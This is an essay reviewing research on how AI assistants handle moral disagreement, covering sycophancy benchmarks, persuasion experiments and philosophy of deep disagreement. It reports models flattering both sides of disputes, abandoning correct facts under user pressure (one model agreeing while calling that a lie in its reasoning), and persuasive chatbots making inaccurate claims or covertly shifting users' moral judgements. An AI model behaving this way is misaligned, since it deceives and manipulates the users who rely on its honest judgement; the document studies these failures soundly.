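It is hard to test whether models recognize bedrock disagreement by having experts label real disputes and counting how often a model agrees with them. People often disagree about which principles explain even a short scenario. Experts could show that a judgement is derived but, as Sen argued, never that it is basic. They also could not confirm that two people agree on every relevant fact. The answer key could therefore include disputes known not to be bedrock, but no confirmed cases of bedrock. A model that always answered "not bedrock" could never be proved wrong, and an assistant trained on such a test might learn never to stop arguing.

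Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing people, because they would decide what each person believes and values. They could write pairs of characters who oppose assisted dying in the same words and equally strongly, but only one of whom would drop the objection on learning that no patients felt pressured. A model that judged by topic or tone would treat both characters alike and get one wrong. Other pairs could differ only in what the characters meant by "killing", or in whether one had overlooked a conflict between their own views. The model would have to ask questions to find these differences, and the researchers could count how many questions it needed.

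Evaluations should also report separately how often a model misses a bedrock dispute and how often it mislabels another dispute as bedrock. If only 5 of 100 invented disputes were bedrock, a model that always answered "not bedrock" would be right 95 times without recognizing any of the 5.

Invented people would not be enough, since real people are less tidy and may not know what their own views depend on. With real people, researchers could score predictions instead of labels:

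1. Two people who disagree each explain their view to an interviewer.
2. The model reads the interviews and a list of factual suppositions. For each supposition, it estimates the probability, *p*, that the person would keep their view.
3. The interviewer asks the person to imagine that the supposition is true, checks that they can really believe it, and asks whether they would keep their view.
4. The researchers record *o* = 1 if the person keeps the view and *o* = 0 if they give it up, and score the prediction as (*p* − *o*)². Lower scores are better.

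A model that is 90 percent sure the person will keep their view scores 0.01 if they do and 0.81 if they don't. Researchers could compare the model's score with those of experienced interviewers, and with its own score when it is given only the topic. If the interviews didn't improve its predictions, those predictions would reflect the topic rather than the person.

A separate part of the test would let the model write its own suppositions, perhaps five for each person, and count how often it found one that changed the person's mind. This would reward a model for finding the belief that the person's view depends on. For some questions, the researchers could show people real evidence and interview them again a few weeks later, because people can be wrong about how they would react.

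Some views would stay the same whatever the models and interviewers tried. The researchers should record each of these as, for example, "unchanged after twelve suppositions" and list the suppositions.

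## Giving up too early

An assistant that stops after one supposition instead of twelve can miss what a user's view depends on. If the assistant in the assisted-dying exchange had treated "killing is not medicine" as a deeply held value and stopped there, the user would not have discovered that they were unsure whether assisted dying should be a crime.

Stopping too early can also leave a false belief uncorrected. The user who misread the assisted-dying bill might then vote against a law they would have supported if they had understood it. Conflicts between a person's own judgements can persist too, because nobody has asked about them.

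Giving up too early may also harm people other than the user. Suppose a father tells an assistant that he reads his sixteen-year-old daughter's messages every night because she lives under his roof. If the assistant answers that every family has its own values, it treats his view as beyond criticism. It could instead ask whether he is worried about something in particular, whether reading the messages has helped, and whether he would read his wife's messages too, since she lives under the same roof. The daughter might have raised these questions, but she isn't in the conversation.

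The user may also take "this comes down to values" to mean that all moral views are equally good. There seems to be no published research on how often this happens, so this risk is more speculative than the others.

### Agreeing with both sides

There is no published test for bedrock disputes, so the closest evidence comes from research on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. This evidence is indirect, because an assistant can call a dispute bedrock without agreeing with anyone, but it shows how readily models abandon a disagreement they could have continued.

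*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) tested whether 11 models would take a consistent side in a moral conflict. It used 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose writers, according to most readers, had done nothing wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. In one post, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing" in an argument. In the retold version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o told both of them that they were not at fault, while a Gemini model sided with the daughter both times.

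On average, the models cleared both people in 48 percent of the pairs. This matters for moral disputes because the two versions in each pair are meant to describe the same events. A model that applied a consistent standard for how parents should speak to their children would give the same verdict whether the parent or the child was asking.

The true rate of sycophancy is probably lower than the measured rate. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, found that 52 percent of the retold posts had lost important details. With only the faithful retellings, the measured rate fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. The answer format may also inflate the rate. The models could answer only that the writer was or was not at fault, but the forum also has a verdict for conflicts in which nobody is at fault. A model that judged a quarrel this way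 would have to clear both people, which could count as sycophancy even though it flattered neither.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on 1,000 pairs in spring 2026, using both the consumer apps and the programming interfaces (APIs) developers use to reach the same models.

| Model | Cleared both people, consumer app | Cleared both people, API |
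|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Three of the four models sided with both people about twice as often in the app as through the API. Most sycophancy research uses APIs, so it may understate what ordinary users encounter. The companies may instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, which could explain the difference, but the study could not test this. Chance explains little of the difference, because 91 percent of the pairs gave the same result in all three repetitions in the apps. Companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

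Cheng and colleagues also tested whether models question users' unsupported assumptions, using statements such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption in 86 percent of cases. However, GPT-4o judged the replies, and Klem and Peters found that the same kind of grading matched human judgement poorly. On replies where two human graders agreed with each other, the humans found an accepted assumption 30 percent of the time and GPT-4o found one 52 percent of the time. The exact rate is therefore less reliable than the broader conclusion that models often let assumptions pass.

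### Giving way under pressure

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations used to measure how soon and how many times a model changes its position when a user pushes back. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object in *FIGS* that SYCON Bench does not distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that changes its position because the user has given it a good reason.

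*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the user always wrong. A language model plays the user, who argues confidently for up to 25 turns using direct pushback and 23 kinds of fallacy. The model under test fails if it asserts the user's claim as its own view without qualification.

When the claim was a factual error, four commercial models had failed in 25 to 51 percent of cases after five turns. After 25 turns, failure rates ranged from 65 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include cases in which the model didn't know the right answer to begin with, at most 8 percent for any model. When the claim was a stereotype about a group of people, the models failed less often, in 20 to 62 percent of cases after 25 turns.

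Neither set of questions tests basic values, since a stereotype is largely a false generalization. But the results are discouraging for moral disputes, which often depend on facts. An assistant that abandons a correct factual claim under pressure may lose the best available way to make progress.

The models often gave in without being persuaded. One simulated user insisted that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, then agreed with the user on the twelfth turn, while describing agreement as a lie in its written reasoning. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the failures they analyzed. Teaching such a model more facts would not help much. Emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position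 in 44 percent of the turns that used them.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested models in conversations that were shorter and more ordinary than a 25-turn argument about stoplights. In each one, a simulated user sends five messages about work, health, family or similar matters. Eight models, all current in September 2026, showed sycophancy in 26 to 64 percent of 390 scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra at 27 percent. Rates would probably be lower in real conversations, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one.

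The most common failure was dropping a well-supported position because the user insisted, was upset or mentioned their status. It occurred in a third of the scenarios on average. Nearly all the failures that the grader cited came after the first reply, so a test with one prompt and one reply would have missed them. No model in these scenarios failed by refusing to change its position when the user supplied good evidence.

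Developers can reduce sycophancy by telling a model to put accuracy first, but in tests this also made replies colder. The instruction cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27 to 3 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64 to 7 percent. In 110 separate scenarios about acknowledging users' feelings, however, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5 to 42 percent. A third set of instructions asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. With it, GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 8 percent of scenarios, and none of the four models tested became colder. The researchers wrote these instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so they may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that an assistant can keep disagreeing with an upset user without lecturing them.

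### Changing a moral verdict

It is harder to tell whether a model has yielded for a bad reason when the question is moral, because there is no agreed answer to compare its response with. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, addressed this by varying things that should make little difference. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may break a promise to prevent serious harm, and asked for answers on a seven-point scale. They then presented a different view and measured how far each model's answer moved.

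Some models' answers depended heavily on who supposedly held a view. When the researchers told GPT-4o that a position it had not favored was its own previous answer, it switched to that position 91 percent of the time. It switched 44 percent of the time when they attributed the position to the user, and 17 percent when they attributed it to another AI. Newer models were less easily misled, and GPT-5.4 switched to its supposed earlier answer only 12 percent of the time.

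Models also closed a larger share of the gap when the other view was close to their own. They closed 30 to 50 percent of it when the view was one or two points away, and 7 to 24 percent when it was four or more points away. Adjusting for the judged quality of the arguments changed this pattern little, so weaker arguments for the distant views don't seem to explain it. The pattern did not appear on factual questions, though only 17 were tested. When an assistant says "I see your point" in a moral dispute, it may therefore be responding to how close the user's view already was to its own, as well as to how good the point is.

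Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had models debate 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, chosen because readers disagreed about them. Two models each gave a verdict and an explanation. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The researchers told the models to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to agree.

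GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1 percent of all the dilemmas when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 0.6 percent when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 percent, depending on the opponent. These percentages include dilemmas on which the models agreed immediately. GPT-4.1 and Claude disagreed at first on only 33.9 percent of the dilemmas, so Claude changed its verdict in about 83 percent of the cases they debated, and GPT-4.1 in about 9 percent.

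Neither figure shows which model reasoned better. Claude may have recognized good arguments or given in too easily, and GPT-4.1 may have had good reason to keep its verdicts or just been stubborn. A second format, in which the models answered in turn and some saw another verdict before giving their own, helps a little. GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed strongly to the verdicts they saw, and Claude did so less. GPT-4.1 hardly ever abandoned a verdict it had already given, but it was strongly influenced by what it read before giving one. That looks more like a habit of sticking to its first answer than a firm moral view.

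These models date from early 2025 and were debating other models. A user who is upset or just repeats themselves may affect an assistant differently from a model that explains its verdict in a paragraph.

### What people change their minds about

Stopping early matters because users sometimes change their minds when the conversation continues. The best-known evidence is Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

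Follow-up experiments suggest that most of the effect came from the facts. It largely disappeared when the model had to argue without facts and evidence, but stayed about the same size when people thought they were talking to a human expert. So people can seem immovable when they have never heard a good answer to their particular evidence. But because a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, these experiments support correcting a user's factual beliefs and don't show that argument would change a basic value.

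Two experiments at the University of Waterloo come closer to moral disagreement. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, studied whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. In the first experiment, 632 Americans rated the idea from 1 to 9. Some then wrote a paragraph about their view, while the rest talked for about four minutes with GPT-3.5, which argued for legal kidney markets in one of four ways:

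- **Utilitarian:** more patients would get a transplant and live.
- **Deontological:** people have a right to decide about their own bodies.
- **Emotional:** patients and their families are suffering while they wait.
- **Narrative:** a story about a woman called Leila, who needs a kidney.

All four kinds of argument moved people toward accepting kidney markets, by roughly half a point on average, and none worked clearly better than the others. People who described themselves as rational or intuitive decision-makers were not noticeably more open to the matching kind of argument. One reason may be that the arguments overlapped. The sample deontological reply in the thesis begins with personal liberty but ends with the lives that more kidneys would save.

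A second experiment, with 867 people and GPT-4o, added free trade as a topic and had the model link its arguments to political parties. Opinions on both topics again shifted by similar amounts. This time, people who remembered the conversation more vividly had changed their views slightly more, but people who remembered the arguments more accurately had not, which is some reason to doubt that the arguments' content produced the whole effect.

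Sheen describes the changes as durable, but the comparison with people who only wrote a paragraph gives weaker support for that. In the first experiment, the two groups still differed after one week, but not significantly after seven or eighteen. In the second, the difference was no longer significant after one week. Many people had also dropped out by the later surveys, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

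Both topics mix facts with values. Whether legal kidney sales would shorten the waiting list is a factual question, as is most of the dispute about how free trade affects wages and prices, but whether a poor person's consent to sell a kidney is good enough is largely a moral question. Sheen measured only people's overall opinion of each policy, so a higher rating could mean that someone learned that thousands die waiting or that they came to care more about personal liberty. The experiments show that people will reconsider a contested policy after a short conversation, which is a reason not to stop at the first firm answer, but not that anyone gave up a basic value.

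### Respecting the user's judgement

An assistant can have good reasons to give way in a moral disagreement. How to vote on a bill or care for a parent is the user's decision, and the user usually knows much more about the circumstances. An assistant also has less reason to be certain about a moral question than about stoplights. If a thoughtful person disagrees with it, that may be a reason to become less confident. Feldman similarly thinks that people who disagree should sometimes suspend judgement. A researcher who counted every softened answer as sycophancy would therefore penalize assistants for being modest.

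A user's disagreement may be a reason for doubt the first time they express it, but repeating it adds no further reason. An assistant can also respect a decision without accepting the reasons for it. Pulipaka and colleagues separate these points in their scoring. A model should keep a supported position when a user only insists, revise it when the user gives a relevant new reason, and leave personal decisions to the user in either case.

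Suppose an assistant tells a user that records from places with assisted dying could show how often patients feel pressured, and the user replies, "I nursed both my parents until they died. I don't need a study." If the assistant answers, "You're right, nobody could understand this better than you," it drops a factual point because of the user's experience and tone, even though caring for two people can't show how often others feel pressured. It could instead keep the point and leave the decision with the user by answering, "That must have been very hard, and how you vote is up to you. I'd still want to see the records, because other families may be different."

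The user could also have said that both parents asked more than once whether they were costing the family too much. That is evidence, even if it comes from only two people. If the assistant now takes the worry about pressure more seriously, it is changing its view for a reason, and in a good transcript it would say what that reason is.

Someone reading a transcript should look first at what the user added just before the assistant changed its answer, then at whether the assistant withdrew its claim or only stopped arguing for it. Stopping is not sycophantic if the user asked to talk about something else. But if the user had said "change my mind", as in OpenAI's example about taxes, giving up early is harder to defend as respectful, because the user asked for the argument.

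Users often give new reasons and apply pressure in the same sentence, which makes some transcripts hard to interpret. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found this difficulty in their experiments, where a narrator's self-critical remarks could change a model's verdict. "I always do this to her" sounds like remorse, but it also reports a pattern of behavior that may be relevant to blame. A model that changes its verdict after such a remark could be responding to the remorse or to the pattern.

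Researchers can often tell whether an assistant gave way to new information or to pressure by running the conversation again in two versions. One keeps the user's new information and removes the distress or insistence, and the other keeps the insistence and removes the information. If the assistant retreats only in the second version, pressure was probably the cause. Researchers can also present the sister's side to the same assistant with equal firmness. If it tells her too that her experience settles the matter, it wasn't deferring to anyone's better judgement.

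The phrase "this comes down to values" needs a separate check. A test that looks for reversals won't catch it, because the assistant hasn't agreed with the user or taken anything back. The reader can look at the user's last claim before the phrase. If that claim was factual, the assistant has probably stopped too early.

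## Pressing too long

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and keep arguing after it has run out of reasons. Suppose the user in the assisted-dying exchange has already answered all of the assistant's arguments, but the assistant spends an hour repeating them. If the user finally says, "Fine, I suppose you're right," the arguments probably didn't change their mind.

### When argument turns into pressure

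*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion means openly offering facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that the other person can think over. Manipulation deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. It always causes *process harm*, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, but it causes *outcome harm* only if it succeeds and the new belief or decision is bad for them.

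An assistant that repeats itself may not be manipulating the user, since it may not be trying to get around their reasoning. But its sixth argument can have much the same effect as manipulation if the user gives in because they are tired or want the conversation to end. Counting suspicious phrases in a transcript won't reliably show whether this has happened. In experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

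People may also follow moral advice without being convinced by the reasons for it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 663 people in the UK everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell their uncle an old laptop for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. A chatbot recommended the selfish option with either sensible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

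The sensible reasons moved people no further than a bare recommendation, although people who read them were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink. The absurd reasons pushed people the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the chatbot as long as its advice seems good enough. At least for the laptop, the bare recommendation may instead have prompted people to supply the reason themselves, since anyone can see why $300 is better than $200. Either way, a user's agreement is weak evidence that the assistant's argument convinced them, and probably weaker still after an hour of pressing.

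Pressing may also reduce the user's trust in the assistant, though the evidence for this is indirect. People rated the chatbot as less trustworthy after it gave absurd reasons, and an assistant that has run out of good arguments is more likely to use poor ones. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasive dialogue, found that smaller models were more likely to repeat themselves in long conversations. A user who has stopped trusting the assistant may ignore an important correction, such as one about what the assisted-dying bill requires. Distrust also doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but followed both equally.

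### Moral judgements after a five-minute conversation

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change moral judgements in a particular direction. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight descriptions of bad behavior, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated them from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the person talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same behavior again.

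In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the behavior and tried to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for a stricter view if it was below 5, and in a randomly chosen direction if it was exactly 5. The researchers instructed it to act as a neutral coach and never reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four, a chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven people rated the behavior again 14 to 16 days later.

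| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate changes were between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The abstract gives the largest change after two weeks as 2.07 standard deviations, but the results section gives it as 2.27. In scale points, which are easier to interpret, the chatbot made people about one and a quarter points stricter or half a point more lenient. It had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the behavior.

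The claim that the changes lasted is less secure. When people answer a question twice, extreme answers tend to drift toward the middle, and this chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle or started from there. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift by separating the high and low ratings in the unrelated conversations. Neither group changed significantly right after the conversation, which supports an immediate effect from the chatbot. Two weeks later, the high ratings had fallen even though no chatbot had argued about them, so some of the lasting leniency may be ordinary drift. They also describe the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the final ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation.

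Participants found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing, so the researchers conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to persuade them. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a conclusion and still like it, so the ratings don't settle whether participants noticed.

The phrase "moral values" in the title is also too strong. The researchers chose behavior that people in a pilot study found moderately wrong, and those people's average confidence in their judgements was only 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. The experiment shows that a short conversation can shift tentative judgements about particular acts, but not that a chatbot can change a principle like "a life is not ours to end". *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) summarizes decades of research in which moralized beliefs and beliefs tied to identity were far harder to change than weakly held ones.

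Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested something closer to a principle. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences, and 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them. A harmful act would do more good than harm in only half of the dilemmas. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two halves to estimate separately how much the person cared about avoiding harmful acts and about good results.

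People moved toward the outlook of the chatbot they had talked to. Two weeks later, the two groups still differed by 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations, down from 0.9 to 1.0 right after the conversations. But the later test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their answers.

In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's reluctance to do harm. The researchers estimated that this lowered support for policies including gun restrictions, mandatory vaccination and legalizing assisted dying, none of which the chatbot had discussed. The estimate assumes that the change in moral outlook caused the change in policy views, which the experiment could not establish directly. If the estimate is right, an assistant could influence a user's vote on assisted dying without mentioning it. Lyu and colleagues call such influence "moral engineering"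 and ask who should decide which principles a chatbot follows.

### More claims, less accuracy

The largest persuasion experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They told each model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight strategies. They also trained some models specifically to persuade.

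Models were most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the person's own moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive models and strategies usually produced the most fact-checkable claims.

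These claims were often less accurate. Across all conversations, 81 percent of claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell to 62 percent, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the conditions designed to be most persuasive, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent information did not have that effect. More likely, a model that tries to produce many claims also produces more inaccurate ones. An assistant that keeps arguing after using its best evidence may have the same problem, although the experiments did not test this.

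Hause Lin and colleagues reached similar conclusions in experiments on elections, published in *Nature* in December 2025. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, brief conversations moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they liked less. This happened even though the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A commentary on the experiments, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warns that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". David Rand, who worked on both papers, told AIhub that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

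A later experiment makes it less likely that facts succeed because political opinions often rest on beliefs that evidence can change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. Some people probably did learn something relevant, but others may have been impressed by the number of points or unable to answer them all.

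### Should an assistant stop sooner than a person would?

One could argue that an assistant should stop sooner than a friend would, because it argues better than most people, doesn't tire, has no stake in the outcome, and has similar arguments with a great many people. Its own values are also uncertain.

The evidence that AI is skilled at persuasion is strong. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with people.

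But much of this advantage came from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An assistant could therefore give up much of its advantage by writing less, without ending the conversation sooner.

Stamina is harder to assess. In *Ψ-Bench*, stronger models kept improving their scores over six turns, but a language model did the scoring. The conversations with debaters lasted at most ten turns, too few to show what happens after an hour. In longer disputes, the assistant may be the one that gives way, as most models did when a simulated user insisted on a falsehood for 25 turns. But a simulated user can't get tired as a person would.

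A patient, well-informed partner may also be what a user needs. Someone who is afraid of burdening their family may have nobody else who will discuss that fear for an hour. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an immediate rise in empathy when people argued for their own side and an AI laid out the counterarguments over several rounds. The effects depended on which side people argued, so conversation with an AI was not enough by itself to produce them. Patience seems harmful mainly when the assistant uses it to push for agreement.

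An assistant also doesn't have to live with the result of pressing too hard. If the user's sister does it, she may lose the user's company at Christmas, which gives her a reason to stop. But having a stake can also make people press longer. The sister may be unable to drop the subject because she is terrified of watching their father suffer, whereas someone with nothing to gain could let it go. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may be less defensive with a chatbot because they don't suspect it of hidden motives. However, the companies behind assistants have commercial interests, so users may be wrong to assume that an assistant is neutral. This is a reason for the assistant to be open about what it is arguing for, but only a weak reason to stop sooner.

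The scale of AI use is a better argument against pressing too long. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. When a thousand people get advice about assisted dying from a thousand different friends, the friends' biases partly cancel out, but an assistant that presses the same values in a thousand conversations biases them all in the same direction. Even a small effect on each person could change what a society thinks and reduce the variety of its moral views.

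The influence may be smaller than this suggests. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* reports that political chatbots have limited impact because it is hard to get many people to engage with them, though this is less of an obstacle for an assistant that people already use for other things. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations would renew it.

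Stopping too early also happens at scale. If an assistant declines to correct a misreading of the assisted-dying bill in a thousand conversations, a thousand people may vote based on the same mistake. An assistant can give everyone the same correct account of a bill without doing harm, so the worry about scale applies much more strongly to values, where giving everyone the same case against a principle may well do harm.

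The assistant's uncertainty about its own values supports a similar distinction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a story from another point of view changed about a quarter of models' moral verdicts. An assistant shouldn't spend an hour pressing a verdict it might have reversed if the user had told the story differently. But people are often unsure of their values too, and can still discuss them usefully by raising considerations without insisting on a conclusion. The assistant's uncertainty is a reason to be tentative about moral questions from its first reply, but not about facts such as what a bill says.

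The argument succeeds when the assistant is urging its own conclusion about something the user may hold as a basic value. The assistant should probably stop sooner than a friend would in that situation, mainly because of scale. The argument is much weaker when the assistant is correcting a fact or asking questions that help users work out what they think. It is also weaker when the user has asked the assistant to argue, although that request doesn't make it any more meaningful if the user concedes out of tiredness.

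### Refusing without persuading

An assistant that stops arguing doesn't have to help with whatever the user decides to do. Suppose the user's father lives where assisted dying is legal and has asked his doctor for it. The user asks the assistant to write a letter in the father's name withdrawing the request. The assistant should refuse, because the letter would deceive the doctor and take the decision away from the father. It could answer, "I won't write this as if it came from him, but I can help you tell him how you feel."

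The assistant can still refuse a request if the user points out that it has admitted having no further arguments against their principle. A refusal only settles what the assistant itself will do, so it doesn't depend on changing what the user believes. Someone could agree completely that a life is not ours to end and still think it wrong to forge the letter. The assistant could also refuse to help the sister obtain a lethal drug illegally without arguing against her view that a dying adult may choose.

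Moral disagreement alone does not justify a refusal either. If the user wants to write to a politician in their own name to oppose an assisted-dying bill, the assistant can help them argue their case well, whatever it said earlier in the conversation.

A refusal can become another way of pressing. If the assistant wouldn't help arrange the father's nursing care until the user accepted his choice, it would be using its help as leverage. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and withholding unrelated help is closer to coercion than to argument. An assistant can also restart the dispute by adding a lecture to every refusal. One sentence explaining why it won't write the letter is enough, and the user can ask for more.

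## Knowing when to stop arguing, and what to say then

Each time an argument fails, an assistant has to decide whether to try another. Fogelin's account of deep disagreement gives little help here because, as Adams pointed out in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep* (2005), Fogelin explains what a deep disagreement is but not how people can tell they are having one.

### The Schiavo case

Adams is a philosopher who also worked as a bioethicist in a hospital, where families and doctors often disagree about treatment. His main example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman who suffered severe brain damage at 26 when her heart stopped. A feeding tube kept her alive for many years. Her husband, Michael, wanted doctors to remove it and said he was following her wishes. Her parents fought to keep it in place.

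The family disagreed about several things, including what Schiavo would have wanted. Michael recalled her saying that she wouldn't want to live on artificial support. Her parents replied that she had never told anyone this, and that her Catholic upbringing suggested the opposite. But both sides agreed that her wishes should count, and they agreed on what kind of evidence would reveal them. Written instructions would have done so, but she had left none. Adams compares this to the question of who killed President Kennedy, where people know what evidence would settle the matter but don't have it.

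The two sides also disagreed about her condition. Michael and some of her doctors believed she was in a persistent vegetative state, with no awareness, while her parents believed she was minimally conscious. An autopsy found massive loss of brain tissue and nothing inconsistent with a vegetative state, but her parents stressed that the examiner had called her brain-injured, not brain dead. The family agreed neither on the answer nor on a test that could settle it. Adams thinks this dispute looks deep, although advances in neuroscience might one day provide a test that everyone accepts. It was still a dispute about facts, so it could not have been a bedrock moral disagreement.

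The dispute over the feeding tube itself was the best candidate for bedrock disagreement. One side held that removing it is always starvation and never permissible, while the other held that removing it is sometimes an act of compassion and respect for the patient's choice. Adams imagines that both sides nevertheless agree that the patient's best interests should settle such cases. Fogelin could object that this principle can't settle the dispute if each side interprets it differently. Adams replies that the two sides can't know this in advance. To establish that their disagreement is deep, they would have to try everything they share and find that none of it helps. They can therefore find out whether the dispute is ordinary only if they "proceed as if it is".

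Adams admits that nobody at a bedside has time to examine two whole systems of belief. He concludes that families and ethics committees should keep offering each other reasons, since they will never be able to know that reasons are useless. But someone also has to decide about the tube, possibly within days. People in a hospital can't keep arguing until they have exhausted every possibility, so Adams needs a stopping point too.

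His reluctance to provide one depends partly on what he thinks would come next. He reads Fogelin as telling people in a deep disagreement to switch to non-rational persuasion, such as appeals to fear or self-interest. The book chapter *Deep Disagreements* also warns that someone who mistakes a hard dispute for a deep one will treat a person who could be persuaded by reasons as if only other means would work. That would be a serious mistake, but an assistant that stops arguing doesn't have to start manipulating. It can say where the disagreement seems to lie and leave it there, which makes stopping by mistake much less harmful.

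### The risk of forcing common ground

Continuing to argue also has risks. In *Treacherous Ascents*, published alongside Adams's paper, Campolo argues that people can reason together only by drawing on knowledge and skills they already share. Two surgeons who discover during an operation that a test result misled them can compare the alternatives in a few words and carry on. Builders who find a pack of wild dogs in a half-finished house share no expertise in dealing with them. If they work out a plan and it fails, they lose some time, but Campolo thinks the damage may be greater if it succeeds, because they will credit their reasoning for what was luck. Over time they may lose the ability to tell when they are competent to reason about something.

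Campolo criticizes the common advice to look for agreement at a more general level. For example, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that both sides of the abortion debate value the sanctity of life and differ only about how to honor it. He then concluded that everyone should be free to honor it in her own way, so an opponent of abortion who had accepted his first claim may feel tricked. Campolo thinks people can still make such appeals, but should present them as tentative.

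An assistant would make this mistake if it told the user in the assisted-dying exchange that they and their sister both want their father to die with dignity, since the siblings may mean different things by "dignity."

The dog example is less convincing as a guide to moral disputes. The builders lack expertise, so they can consult an expert, but there is no such expert on whether a life is ours to end. Campolo also uses thought experiments, not evidence, to argue that lucky successes harm people's reasoning. The warning about success is still useful for developers, who might otherwise reward an assistant whenever a user concedes, even out of tiredness.

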